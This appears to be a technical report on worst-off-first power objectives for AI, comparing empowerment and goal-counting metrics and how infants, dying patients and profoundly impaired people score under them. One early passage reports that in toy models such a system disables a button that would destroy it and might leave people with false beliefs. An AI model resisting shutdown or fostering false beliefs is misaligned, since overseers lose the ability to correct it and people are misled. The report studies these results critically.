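# Worst-off-first power objectives for AI and people whose power cannot be raised

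## What a worst-off-first power objective is, and who has almost no power

A worst-off-first power objective directs an AI system to protect and increase people's power to bring about outcomes they might want, giving priority to whoever has the least power. It draws on two bodies of research. Since the mid-2000s, robotics and AI researchers have worked on measuring how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Economists and philosophers have worked for much longer on ranking distributions in which some people have more than others. Together, these give a designer a number for each person and a rule for comparing lists of such numbers. The difficulty is that some people's number is zero or close to it, and may stay there whatever the system does.

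### Why anyone would want this

A more familiar approach is for the system to work out what people want and help them get it. In an assistance game, a standard model of this approach, the machine starts out unsure of a person's utility function (a numerical summary of their preferences) and learns it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that this requires a true utility function to exist and to be recoverable, but people's goals change and their behaviour often doesn't reveal them. With a power objective, the system doesn't need to know which goal a person has. It needs a model of what each person could bring about if they had various goals, and it tries to keep many of those goals within reach.

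The other attraction is safety. An AI system that seizes control lowers human power suddenly, and one that makes people dependent on it may lower it slowly. An objective that measures human power counts both as losses. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the same proposal, adds that the ability to pursue diverse goals is essential to wellbeing, so that one quantity might serve both safety and wellbeing.

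Some of the hoped-for good behaviour follows from the mathematics, at least in toy models. In the 2026 paper, the system asks for confirmation before it carries out an order that may be a mistake. With a human error rate of 10% and mild impatience, it acts after one confirmation. It also makes binding commitments, because people plan better when they know how a machine will react. Other results are less welcome. The system will usually let people pause it, but under most parameter settings it disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would take away the power its help gives people. It might also leave people with false beliefs about one another when true ones would make their goals harder to reach. These results are derivations and conjectures about stylised situations, not observations of how such a system behaves among real people.

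A more basic worry is that people give up options on purpose. Someone who takes vows, or spends their savings on a year at sea, has fewer options afterwards and may be glad of it. A system that protects options too strongly would get in the way. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system slowly learns which goals people have and gives those more weight, though this brings back some of the guessing that the approach was meant to avoid.

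### Whose power, and why the least powerful first

An AI system that raises only one person's power can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied small simulated grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's control over future states, then compared the bystander's control with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the generated environments. The assistant's objective left out the bystander but included nothing hostile to them. The percentages tell us little about offices or hospitals, since the "humans" were programs following fixed policies, but it is plausible that clearing one person's path can block another's where space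 is tight. Changing the assistant's objective while keeping the layouts fixed also changed the rate substantially.

The objective should cover everyone it affects, so it needs a way to weigh one person's power against another's. Simply adding up everyone's power would not protect the weakest, because the total can rise while they lose power if the strongest gain more. Heitzig and Potham do not want the system to concentrate power in a few hands, so they adopt the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics. Under this principle, a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one counts as an improvement as long as it does not reverse their order. They go further in the 2026 version, where some losses of power cannot be offset by any gain to an equally powerful second person, however large. This strongly protects a person's last bit of choice, a protection they connect with the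 idea of minimal individual rights.

There is also a practical argument for putting the worst-off first. When a system treats them badly, people with few options often cannot complain, leave, or hire help, as people with many options usually can, so mistakes at their expense are more likely to go uncorrected. The moral idea that the worst-off have first claim is old and best known from John Rawls's theory of justice.

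Power objectives differ in how much priority they give the worst-off. Heitzig and Potham use a weighted sum rule, which adds up transformed power scores so that gains to less powerful people count more, but not infinitely more. Maximin and leximin give the worst-off absolute priority. Both maximin and leximin are defined in terms of people's power scores.

### Power in bits

A power score measures, in bits, how many different outcomes a person can bring about. If a person has two buttons that always work, one that switches on a lamp and one that opens a door, they have one reliable two-way choice, and their score is 1 bit. With eight buttons that have eight different results, the score is 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In general, a reliable choice among k outcomes is worth log₂ k bits. If every button rings the same bell and the person has to press one, only one outcome is possible, so the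 score is log₂ 1 = 0 however many buttons there are.

Because of the logarithm, an extra option counts for more among people who have few, even before any rule about the worst-off is applied. Going from one button to two adds one bit, while going from eight to nine adds about 0.17 bits.

The goal-counting score of Heitzig and Potham also measures how reliably a person can attain each of many possible goals, so a choice between two certain outcomes scores higher than a choice between two coin tosses. The older measure, empowerment, is the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. Yang and colleagues, who use a closely related measure, illustrate the idea with two agents locked in separate rooms. The one with a key has more power, even if it doesn't use the key. The example also shows that a score depends on both the person and their situation, so a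 key, a ramp or an interpreter can change it.

These scores in bits measure only how much control a person has, not how good their life is or what they are worth. Heitzig and Potham were inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's notion of capability, which means what a person is really able to do and to be, but Sen did not think capability could be assessed by counting options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* contrasts being able to buy a tenth brand of washing powder with being able to vote. It also gives Sen's example of malaria, where wiping out the disease improves people's capability without adding to their list of options. Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave out such value judgments because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to draw up and would require a machine to understand what things mean to people.

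### Maximin and leximin

Write sᵢ(a) for the score of person i if the system takes option a, and suppose there are n people. Maximin ranks options by the score of the worst-off person alone:

a is at least as good as b exactly when min{s₁(a), …, sₙ(a)} ≥ min{s₁(b), …, sₙ(b)}.

If one option gives two people 1 and 6 bits and another gives them 2 and 2, maximin picks the second, although the total falls from 7 to 4.

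Leximin compares the worst-off first and, if they tie, the second-worst-off, and so on upwards. Sort the scores under each option from lowest to highest, so that s₍₁₎(a) is the lowest, s₍₂₎(a) the next, and so on. Then

a is better than b exactly when, for some position k, s₍ⱼ₎(a) = s₍ⱼ₎(b) for every j < k, and s₍ₖ₎(a) > s₍ₖ₎(b).

If the two sorted lists are identical, the options are equally good. Suppose three people score 2, 3 and 6 under one option and 2, 4 and 4 under another. Maximin ranks the options equally because the lowest score in both is 2. Leximin then compares the second-lowest scores and ranks the second option higher, because 4 is more than 3. Since leximin compares positions in the sorted lists, the second-worst-off person may differ between the options.

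### Who is at the floor

A power score's floor is the lowest value it can take. A person is at the floor if their score is at or very near that value, and a score is unraisable if no action open to the AI system would increase it. The two conditions often occur together, but they are distinct, and it is much harder to establish that a score is unraisable. Three groups of people are likely to have scores near the floor, and the difference between them is mostly one of time.

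Newborns have low power scores because they can do little besides cry, but most will have ordinary adult power in twenty years. According to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, fewer than 5 million children under five died in 2023, which is fewer than 4 for every 100 births in a typical recent year.

The order is reversed for dying people, many of whom have had decades of ordinary power and may have only days left. This pattern is becoming more common. The same UN report projects that more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s will occur at age 80 or over, up from 17% in 1995. The groups overlap, since a baby who dies at six months belongs to both and never gains the power that would usually come later.

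People with lifelong severe cognitive impairment may have no high-scoring period, either earlier or later in life. The World Health Organization's international classification of diseases, ICD-11, as reproduced in *Recognising Basic Health Literacy Capabilities*, describes the profound form as intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour about four or more standard deviations below the mean, with very limited communication and typically a need for daily support. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the severity bands of the Global Burden of Disease study, defines it as an IQ below 20. Cut-offs are looser in practice. Zandbelt, Bakker-van Gijssel and colleagues (2024), in *Health problems in children with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities*, reviewed 22 studies and found IQ cut-offs from 20 to 35. A diagnosis also doesn't measure power,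 since someone who can turn towards one carer and away from another has some influence over what happens next.

These lives are also not necessarily short. Yu, Sheehan and colleagues (2026) examined 1,301 deaths of adults with severe or profound intellectual disability in England in *Avoidable mortality, clinical outcomes and determinants of premature death among adults*. The median age at death was 57.9 years, compared with 81.9 in the general adult population, and they classed 39.5% of the deaths as avoidable through prevention or treatment. An AI system could evidently do a great deal for people in this group, whether or not its help raised their power as measured in bits.

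As for how many people this is, the UN projects 132 million births and 63 million deaths for 2025, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), an Our World in Data page that now covers 2025. These are projections because the 2024 edition of the UN's flagship population report has estimates only up to 2023. The best available estimate for profound impairment is indirect. According to Yu and colleagues, 1% to 3% of people have an intellectual disability, and in about 5% of those it is severe or profound. That is 0.05% to 0.15% of the world's 8.2 billion people, or very roughly 4 to 12 million. This is too high for profound impairment alone, since it includes severe impairment.

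Births and deaths are yearly flows, but a system that compares scores at a given moment is affected by how many people are near the floor at once. That number includes about 130 million infants if infants stay there for their first year, and about 1.2 million dying people if they spend a week there on average. Both durations are guesses, but no plausible guess brings the number to zero. At world-average rates, a city of one million has about 16,000 births and 7,700 deaths a year, and 500 to 1,500 residents with a severe or profound intellectual disability. A system that serves a city therefore encounters the problem every day, though an assistant that serves one healthy adult may never encounter it.

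Designing the objective for ordinary adults and adding everyone else afterwards would repeat a move that Sen criticised in Rawls, who wanted to settle the principles of justice for the "normal" case first and extend them to disability later. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Sen objected that such cases are far from abnormal and that a structure built without them may exclude them permanently. His objection applies with some force here, because a worst-off-first rule starts with these people.

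### Four people and four options

Consider a system that serves only four people. Ana is in a coma. Ben has a profound cognitive impairment. Cora has few options and Dev has many. The system can do one of four things, with these scores in bits:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cora | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2. Help Cora | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Run a very costly programme for Ben | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2 |
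| 4. The AI takes all control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for Ana, Ben and Cora are invented. Ana's are all zero because we assume that none of the four options gives her any power, which in practice would need proof.

In outcomes rather than bits, option 1 lets Cora reliably bring about two outcomes and Dev sixteen. Option 2 raises Cora to eight without reducing anyone else's number. Option 3 takes resources from both Cora and Dev, so Dev drops to four and Cora to the equivalent of about 1.4, while Ben rises from 1 to roughly 1.0007. Under option 4, no one can affect any outcome.

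Using a worst-off-first objective to make this choice raises two questions. First, since Ana's score is the same in every row, does the objective rate all the options as equally good, including helping Cora and seizing all control? Second, when a score at the bottom can change very slightly, as Ben's can, does the objective favor strange options that hardly anyone would choose?

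## What a score of zero means in different measures of power

Ana, the coma patient in the four-person example, scored 0 bits under every option. Her score depends partly on how the designer measures power. One published formula gives a person with no influence over anything a score of exactly 0, whatever happens around them. Another gives them −3 bits on a ward where each day brings one of eight surprises and 0 on a ward where every day is the same. Under a third, they can score more than 5 bits. The choice of measure therefore determines what a person without influence scores, and it can also determine whether a person's score can be raised.

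### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the oldest of these measures. They took it from communication theory, in which engineers calculate how much information a sender can get through a noisy line. A person's actions play the part of the message sent, and whatever the person senses afterwards is the message received. Write A for the action, S′ for what the person senses later, and p(s|a) for the probability of sensing s after action a. Empowerment is then

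E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = Σₐ Σₛ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].

Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a, and p(s) is the resulting overall probability of sensing s. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the average number of bits that S′ reveals about A. "Max" means the calculation uses the mix of actions that makes this number largest. An "action" can also be a sequence of several moves, with S′ measured after the last move.

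If p(s|a) is the same for every action, it equals p(s). The fraction is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so E = 0. The score is never negative, and it is zero only when the person's actions make no difference to what they sense. Any influence gives a positive score, though it may be tiny. If the person has two buttons that each do what they should 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the score is 0.53 bits. At 60%, it is 0.03 bits.

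Klyubin and colleagues deliberately counted only effects that the agent perceives. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, it adds nothing to your empowerment. But someone who can move either thumb and feel which one moved has 1 bit of empowerment, even if nothing else in the room changes. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out that a mirror, or a computer command that echoes whatever one types, trivially gives a great deal of this kind of control. Later researchers therefore often measured effects on states of the world instead of on the person's sensations.

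That replacement matters for dying people. Someone with a few hours left who can still sign a will may decide who lives in their house for the next thirty years, but they will sense none of it. Cannell writes that an agent about to die has near-zero empowerment. This is right if S′ is what the person will sense, but it doesn't follow if S′ is the state of the world. But if states of the world count, then so does the neuron, and so does a twitch that shifts a blanket. Hardly anyone then scores exactly 0 unless the designer decides which differences between states matter.

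The "max" creates a more serious problem because it ranges over every mix of actions, as though the person could produce any of them at will. Klyubin and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they ask the reader to imagine an agent with "free will", but it is false for a person whose movements are involuntary. Suppose a patient has eight distinct involuntary movements, such as a blink, a twitch of the left hand and a jerk of the right foot. An AI system fits motion sensors so that each movement reliably produces a different pattern of coloured lights. The score is now 3 bits, the same as for a person with eight working buttons, even though the patient has chosen nothing. If the measure counts states of the world, the score is 3 bits even if the patient can't see the lights.

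Cannell describes the same kind of overcounting in people with ordinary abilities. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and channel capacity counts that sequence among your possible actions even though you could never work it out. Cannell suggests counting only what a person could feasibly do. This would rule out some fantastic possibilities for most people, but it might rule out every possibility for the patient with eight twitches.

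### Goal-counting and scores below zero

The 2025 formula of Heitzig and Potham starts from what the person might want:

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)²

The sum runs over a list of possible goals g, each of which is a set of outcomes. V(g) is the probability that g comes about if the person wants it and behaves as the AI system predicts. The exponent ζ (zeta) makes reliable outcomes count for more. It can be any number above 1, and the paper uses 2. Eight working buttons still score 3 bits, because V(g) is 1 for each of the eight goals.

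The wired lights don't raise the score under this formula, as long as the system's model of the person is right. Involuntary movements don't depend on what the patient wants. If all eight movements are equally common, each light pattern has a probability of 1/8 whichever one the patient would like, and W = log₂ (8 × 1/64) = −3 bits. Without the wiring, the room is certain to stay dark and the score is higher, at log₂ 1 = 0.

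The same arithmetic also rewards making outcomes more predictable for people who cannot influence them. Anyone who faces eight equally likely outcomes and has no influence over them scores −3, and anyone who faces one certain outcome scores 0. For example, a care-home resident may have no say in the day's activity, which staff draw by lot from eight options each afternoon. An AI system that replaced the draw with bingo every day would raise the resident's score by 3 bits, even though the resident would still have no say. Going from one fixed activity to a reliable choice among eight would raise the score by the same amount. Some people do much better with a fixed routine, but that benefit is separate from power.

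Heitzig and Potham accept negative scores on purpose. They interpret k equally likely outcomes beyond the person's influence as a case in which "nature" has all the control, and they find it natural for this to lie as far below zero as the person's own full control lies above it. The exponent 2 has exactly that effect. One can also see where the negative part comes from. With this exponent, and for a fully rational person whose goals are the individual outcomes, W is at least as large as

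max [I(A; S′) − H(S′|A)],

where H(S′|A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. For a person without influence, I(A; S′) is zero. What is left is the unpredictability of their surroundings with a minus sign in front, and in the eight-outcome case that is −3, the same as W.

The floor therefore depends on the goal list. With k mutually exclusive goals, it is −log₂ k, so a designer who splits each of the eight activities into a morning and an afternoon version lowers it to −4 without changing anyone's life. Even Ana's score of zero is uncertain. In the 2025 paper's example of a coma, the patient can reach only one goal, staying alive, and so scores 0. If the list instead had a separate goal for each of eight nurses who might be on duty tonight, and the system couldn't predict the rota, the same patient would score −3. Giving the system the rota might then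 appear to help the patient.

A person with weak influence can score lower than a person with none. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and the one the person wants comes about 60% of the time because carers often misread their signals. Both goals have V(g) = 0.6, so W = log₂ (2 × 0.36) ≈ −0.47. If the AI system ignores the signals and always brings about the same outcome, W rises to 0. With two outcomes, ignoring the signals raises W whenever the person would otherwise get the outcome they want less than about 71% of the time (1/√2). Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this case, which comes from applying their formula here. Empowerment correctly falls when the signals are ignored, from 0.03 bits to 0.

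### The 2026 version

In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham keep the logarithm and the square but change what goes into them:

I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)²

C(g) is 1 if goal g already holds. Otherwise it is γ times its value one step later, averaged over what may happen. Here γ (gamma) is a number just below 1 that makes delayed goals count for less. If the world ends with the goal unattained, C(g) is 0. A new "coverage" axiom requires every possible state of the world to satisfy at least one goal on the list. At any moment at least one C(g) is therefore 1, so the sum is at least 1 and the score cannot be negative. Negative scores return in some worked examples where the axiom is set aside, including the one that justifies the exponent 2.

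The axiom moves the floor to zero but leaves the reward for predictability in place. An appendix gives a convenient way to see this. To avoid having to draw up a list of goals, it counts every possible state of the world as one. For a world that branches like a tree, the score then follows a recursion:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ² Σ q(s′)² 2^I(s′)

Here s is the present state, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and q(s′) is the probability that s′ comes next if the person aims for it. The 1 stands for the present state, which counts as a goal already attained.

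Now take a person with no influence at all whose future is a long, fully predictable sequence. There is only one next state and it is certain, so q = 1. If the sequence is long enough, the next state has practically the same score as the present one. Writing x for 2^I, the recursion becomes

x = 1 + γ²x, so x = 1/(1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.99, a value both papers use in examples, x is about 50.25 and the score is log₂ 50.25 ≈ 5.65 bits. If instead each step is a random draw among eight equally likely states, every q is 1/8 and

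x = 1 + 8 × (1/64) × γ²x = 1 + γ²x/8.

Then x is about 1.14 and the score is about 0.19 bits. Both figures were calculated for this report using Heitzig and Potham's recursion.

So two people with equally little influence differ by nearly 5.5 bits because one of them has a steadier environment. The measure counts each state that is bound to arrive as a goal the person can attain. Nothing in the calculation refers to what the person does, so a stone in the same surroundings would also score 5.65 bits. Someone who makes one reliable choice among eight outcomes, after which the model ends, scores only 3.14. The score also depends on the length of the model's time steps. If each step is halved and γ is adjusted to keep the discount for a given delay the same, the score of the person without influence rises to 6.64 bits, although nothing in their life has changed.

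For most people the effect is negligible. A person with a reliable two-way choice at each of 100 steps scores about 98 bits, while someone carried along a predictable path of the same length scores 5.45 bits. But for a person at the floor, predictability may make up the entire score. Any rule that prioritizes low scores will then direct the system's efforts towards predictability.

The table gives the scores for a single step, in bits, with γ = 0.99 and every outcome counted as a goal.

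| Situation | Empowerment | Goal-counting, 2025 | Goal-counting, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome, no influence | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Eight equally likely outcomes, no influence | 0 | −3 | 0.17 |
| Eight involuntary movements wired to eight lights | 3 | −3 | 0.17 |
| Two outcomes, and the wanted one occurs 60% of the time | 0.03 | −0.47 | 0.77 |
| Reliable choice among eight outcomes | 3 | 3 | 3.14 |

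Both goal-counting scores rank a guaranteed outcome that nobody asked for above a weak but real influence. Empowerment ranks these two correctly but fails in the wired lights case.

### People who choose imperfectly

Empowerment takes no account of how well a person chooses. A system that maximises it would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's scores include a model of human error. In the simplest version, a person with k options picks the one they want with probability

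e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β (beta) measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at β = 3 they pick the right one of two about 95% of the time. Every extra option adds a goal but makes a mistake more likely. With the exponent 2, the highest score comes at roughly e^β − 1 options, which for β = 3 is 19. This is a sensible way to keep an AI system from burying people in choices.

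The feature that protects most people from an overwhelming menu is less sensible for people who choose unreliably. Below β ≈ 0.88, which means picking the wanted one of two options less than 71% of the time, the formula gives its highest score to a menu with one item. (This also follows from applying the formula here, and it holds for both versions.) It would leave someone with a severe cognitive impairment no choice, and it would count the change as a gain in their power.

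The fuller model in both papers is more useful for these people. It treats behaviour as a mixture of habit and imperfect deliberation, and it lets β vary with the person's state, which gives the system a reason to bring about states in which the person chooses better. Someone who is in pain, sedated or surrounded by noise may choose much less reliably than when rested and comfortable, so treating the pain can raise the score by helping the person choose better.

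All this depends on estimating β correctly. Heitzig and Potham suggest doing this from observation, and they cite research that classifies mental workload from EEG recordings of brain activity. They also warn that a flawed training process could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. The opposite error is at least as worrying for people whose power is near the minimum. If a system wrongly concludes that a woman who cannot speak chooses at random, it will offer her only one option, and she will then have no opportunity to show that it was wrong.

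### The fence at the top of the stairs

Defenders and critics of empowerment objectives have argued about whose understanding the calculation should use. For example, a fence at the top of a staircase lowers a toddler's power if the calculation uses the toddler's understanding, because the toddler doesn't know what the fence is for and sees only that it takes away somewhere to go. The AI system understands that an open staircase can lead to injury or death, which would leave the child with little or no power, so the fence raises the child's power if the calculation uses the system's better understanding.

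Those who favour using the system's picture say the system does not need a model of human irrationality, because its picture already includes the danger stairs pose to toddlers. Critics reply that a perfectly rational agent would never fall down the stairs by mistake, so the fence protects only someone who makes mistakes. The system can account for the fence's value only if it can predict what this child is likely to do, and modelling how people fall short of rationality is among the hardest parts of getting an AI system to do what people want.

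The critics seem right about this, but the two sides are partly talking about different inputs. The system should use the best information it has to predict what happens after a fall, but what the child will do, and can do on purpose, depends on the child. If the system used its own knowledge for that as well, it would credit the child with every plan that an expert could carry out in a toddler's body. As in Cannell's cryptocurrency problem, a newborn within range of a voice-controlled speaker would then have considerable power, because some sequence of noises would order groceries.

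Heitzig and Potham's 2025 formulas already use two separate estimates of how likely a person is to reach a goal. The first is based on the person's own expectations and is used only to predict what the person will do. The second is based on the system's best knowledge of what will actually follow, and it is used to calculate the power score. The fence can then raise the child's score, provided the system gives enough weight to the child's later power. A fence around every chair could also raise the score if the system overestimates how often toddlers fall off chairs.

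### A check for designers

With any formula, a designer can ask whether the score rises only when the person's own choices matter more. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) has a similar aim, defining assistance as maximising the influence of the human's actions on what happens. But the question should be about choices, because the wired lights example shows that "actions" is too broad for people with involuntary movements.

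A simple test for a goal-counting score is to compute it twice, once as usual and once for an imaginary person who makes the same movements equally often but without regard to what they want. The difference is the part of the score that comes from choosing. By the 2025 formula, the care-home resident and their imaginary counterpart both score −3 under the lottery and 0 under daily bingo, so the difference is always zero and the 3-bit gain disappears. The person with 60% influence scores −0.47 and their imaginary counterpart −1, a difference of 0.53 bits. If the AI system takes that influence away, the difference falls to zero even though the ordinary score goes up. The 5.65 bits of the person in the predictable sequence also disappear.

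This difference should not be the objective. Under the simple model of human error, it keeps growing as the menu gets longer, however often the person picks the wrong item, so maximizing it would bring back the overwhelming menus that the original score avoids. It is more useful as a warning. If an option raises someone's score but not the difference, the designer should find out what the system is actually being rewarded for.

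The empowerment formula contains no goals, so it needs a different precaution: the designer has to restrict the "max" to actions the person can produce on purpose. Both precautions fail if the system's model confuses twitches and choices. No formula can tell them apart, so someone has to observe the person, for example by giving them a switch that does something they might care about and seeing whether they use it differently when it stops working.

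## Finding out whether a person's power can be raised

A person's measured power can be zero for three reasons. They may have no influence because they take no deliberate actions. They may have influence that the test can't detect, like a paralysed man who could answer with his eyes when staff only check whether he can squeeze a hand. Or they may be able to choose, but nothing around them responds to their choices and the AI system can't change that, as when a hospital scheduling system can't fit a sensor to a patient's eyelid.

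When only the means are missing, the zero is real, but it depends on the situation as much as on the person. *Grounding the right to live in the community* (Bannister and Venkatapuram, 2020) makes the same point about capability. A system may be unable to raise a score that a therapist could raise with a few hundred dollars of equipment. But if the scheduling system can message that therapist, asking for help is an action that may raise the score, and a designer should count such requests before calling anyone's score unraisable.

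### Switches and music

A microswitch is a sensor that turns a very small movement, such as closing an eyelid, into a signal for a device. Researchers have used microswitches for years with people who have profound intellectual and multiple disabilities, and their experiments are a good model for testing whether someone has control.

In *A Technology System to Help People With Multiple Disabilities*, Lancioni, Alberti and colleagues (2025) worked with eight adults aged 27 to 48. All had severe to profound intellectual disability, restricted arm movement and little or no sight, and none could speak. Each sat at a desk with two everyday objects fixed to it while a webcam tracked their hands. Touching an object started ten seconds of music or something else the person liked in some of the five-minute sessions, and did nothing in others.

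Without the music, the adults averaged between about 3 and 6.5 touches a session. When touching started the music, the averages rose to between 10 and 18. They fell when the researchers disconnected the music and rose to between 13 and 19.5 when the researchers reconnected it. Since the software ignored touches for ten seconds after each one that counted, nobody could record more than 30 a session. By the end, the adults were keeping their music on for roughly 43% to 65% of the session.

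The researchers also ran sessions in which the music played throughout, whatever the person did. If music excited people into moving, they would have touched the objects often in these sessions too, but they didn't. Touching increased only when it affected the music, which is hard to explain as involuntary movement.

Lancioni, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *A microswitch-aided program to enable people with extensive multiple disabilities*, gave ten people aged 13 to 45 two switches each, placed within reach of a hand, head or leg. Finding suitable movements took 4 to 12 sessions per person. Before the switches worked, each person averaged between 2.5 and 9 presses per ten-minute session. Once the switches worked, the averages rose to between 13 and 25, and the increase was significant for all ten people. The equipment cost about $550.

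Both switches brought the same kind of reward, so the second switch made the choice easier to express without adding an outcome. A choice between music and no music gives at most 1 bit. To exceed that, someone has to link each switch to a different event, as *Possible assistive technology solutions* recommends. With one switch for music and another to call a carer, the person has three possible outcomes (music, a call to the carer, or neither), which gives up to 1.58 bits.

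These studies selected people who already reacted to sounds or other stimuli and could make a usable movement, so they can't be used to estimate what share of people with profound disabilities would succeed. But they give reason to doubt the figures for Ben in the four-person example, where a very costly programme gains him 0.001 bits. A phone and two switches might let a real person with his diagnosis choose between music and silence.

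### What babies can control

Newborns can choose between sounds if someone connects the sounds to their sucking. *A Melodic Contour Repeatedly Experienced by Human Near-Term Fetuses* describes a procedure in which a quick suck brings one sound and a slower suck brings another. Babies learn to make the response that brings the sound they prefer, which is a two-way choice of up to 1 bit. *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen* recounts an experiment in which DeCasper and Fifer found that newborns who had spent at most 12 hours with their mothers changed their sucking to hear their own mother read a nursery rhyme. Newborns don't make this effort for every recording, as that paper's title indicates.

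Control may matter even to babies born early. In *Recorded Contingent Caregiver Voice Independently Improves Neural Speech Processing*, Kjeldsen, Moran and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial that 191 preterm infants completed. In one group, babies who sucked hard enough on a dummy heard ten seconds of a caregiver's recorded voice. In the other, the voice played regardless of what the baby did. The babies who controlled the voice later showed a somewhat stronger brain response to speech sounds, although they had probably heard less of the recording. The effect was small (0.31 standard deviations on the left side of the head, and just short of significance on the right). A brain response to speech also doesn't measure how much control the babies had.

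With slightly older babies, researchers have mostly tied a ribbon from one leg to a hanging mobile. Babies kick more when kicking moves the mobile, but psychologists disagree about why. It could be excitement, simple learning from rewards, or an understanding that they are making the mobile move.

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, addressed the first possibility with 16 infants aged three to four months. Before attaching the ribbon, an experimenter moved the mobile, and the babies' foot movement fell by 34%, so a moving mobile alone evidently did not excite them into kicking. With the ribbon attached, the babies moved the foot about 10.1 metres in their most active minute, compared with 6.1 metres a minute when the experimenter moved the mobile. They kept up this rate after the researchers detached the ribbon, perhaps because they were trying to get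 the mobile going again.

Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, do not find the evidence from kicking convincing. They point out that a baby might kick out of frustration when the mobile stops, and that in earlier work the extra kicking was not specific to the leg that had been attached. To test whether babies adapt their actions to changing circumstances, they showed 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months pictures with objects in two opposite corners and then covered each picture. Wherever a baby looked, a small patch of the cover disappeared. The corners varied between pictures, and the babies looked more towards whichever ones hid the objects.

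This preference grew during each trial, which the researchers take as a sign of learning. But by then parts of the objects were showing and might have attracted the babies' eyes. A later phase provides stronger evidence, because the babies still looked more at the covered areas around the objects after the researchers turned off the uncovering effect, even when the analysis left out looks at visible parts.

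A baby's power score depends on whether what the baby wants affects outcomes, and learning from rewards can be enough for that. A designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether babies experience themselves as causes. Flexible control matters because it adds outcomes. A baby who can only kick more or less has one two-way choice, while a baby who can direct their gaze has several.

A failed test doesn't prove much either. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), babies of five to six months heard a toy monkey repeat their sounds. The 30 babies in the analysis vocalized more and more while it worked, but showed no significant burst of testing when it stopped. Another 24 became too upset to finish. *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and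 colleagues, 2021) suggests that the mobile test is also less robust in laboratories than in babies' homes. A baby who does nothing may just be tired or unsettled by a strange room.

### Patients who do not respond

Ana, who is in a coma, can't press a switch, but she might still be able to follow an instruction in her head. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) studied 353 adults with disorders of consciousness at six centres. They gave patients instructions such as imagining a game of tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for matching brain activity using functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp), or both.

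Of the 241 patients who did not visibly obey commands, 60 (25%) responded in this hidden way. These 60 included 28 of the 140 patients classed as comatose or vegetative at the bedside examination. Among patients with traumatic injuries, 36% responded, compared with 9% of those whose brains had lost oxygen, for example in a cardiac arrest. The 25% figure cannot be applied to all unresponsive patients, because the long-term patients had survived their injuries and reached a specialist centre, and the share varied from 2% to 45% between centres.

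The same tests failed to detect a response in 69 of the 112 patients who did visibly obey commands. Imagining a movement repeatedly for several minutes probably takes more memory and attention than doing it once at the bedside. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient cannot respond.

Positive results can be wrong too. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) applied ten published EEG analyses to recordings of patients who had been given no command, so any positive result was false. Seven of the analyses gave positive results for at most 7% of patients, but the other three did so for between 14% and 23%. With one of those three, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

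Bodien and colleagues cite another of those three methods among the EEG procedures their centres had tried on healthy volunteers, so some of their 60 positive results may be false. It's hard to say how many, because Gorenshtein and colleagues had to rebuild the analyses and used automatic rules where the original researchers had cleaned the data by hand. They also found a correction for this method that reduced false positives to 0.8% in new patients. The corrected method still gave a positive result in 93% of sessions in which stroke patients really were imagining movements.

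As a rough illustration of how these error rates affect a diagnosis, suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to be able or unable to follow commands, and the test detects 38% of those who can, as it did among patients who visibly obeyed. If the false-positive rate is 5%, a negative result lowers the probability that the patient can follow commands from 50% to only 39%, while a positive result raises it to 88%. If the false-positive rate is 23%, a positive result raises it to only 62%.

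At the 5% rate, seven negative results in a row would bring the probability down to about 5%, but only if the misses are independent. A patient who cannot hear the instructions will fail all seven tests. Seven attempts would also give a patient with no ability about a 30% chance of at least one false positive. Trying a different kind of test is better than repeating the same one.

### Locked-in and dying people

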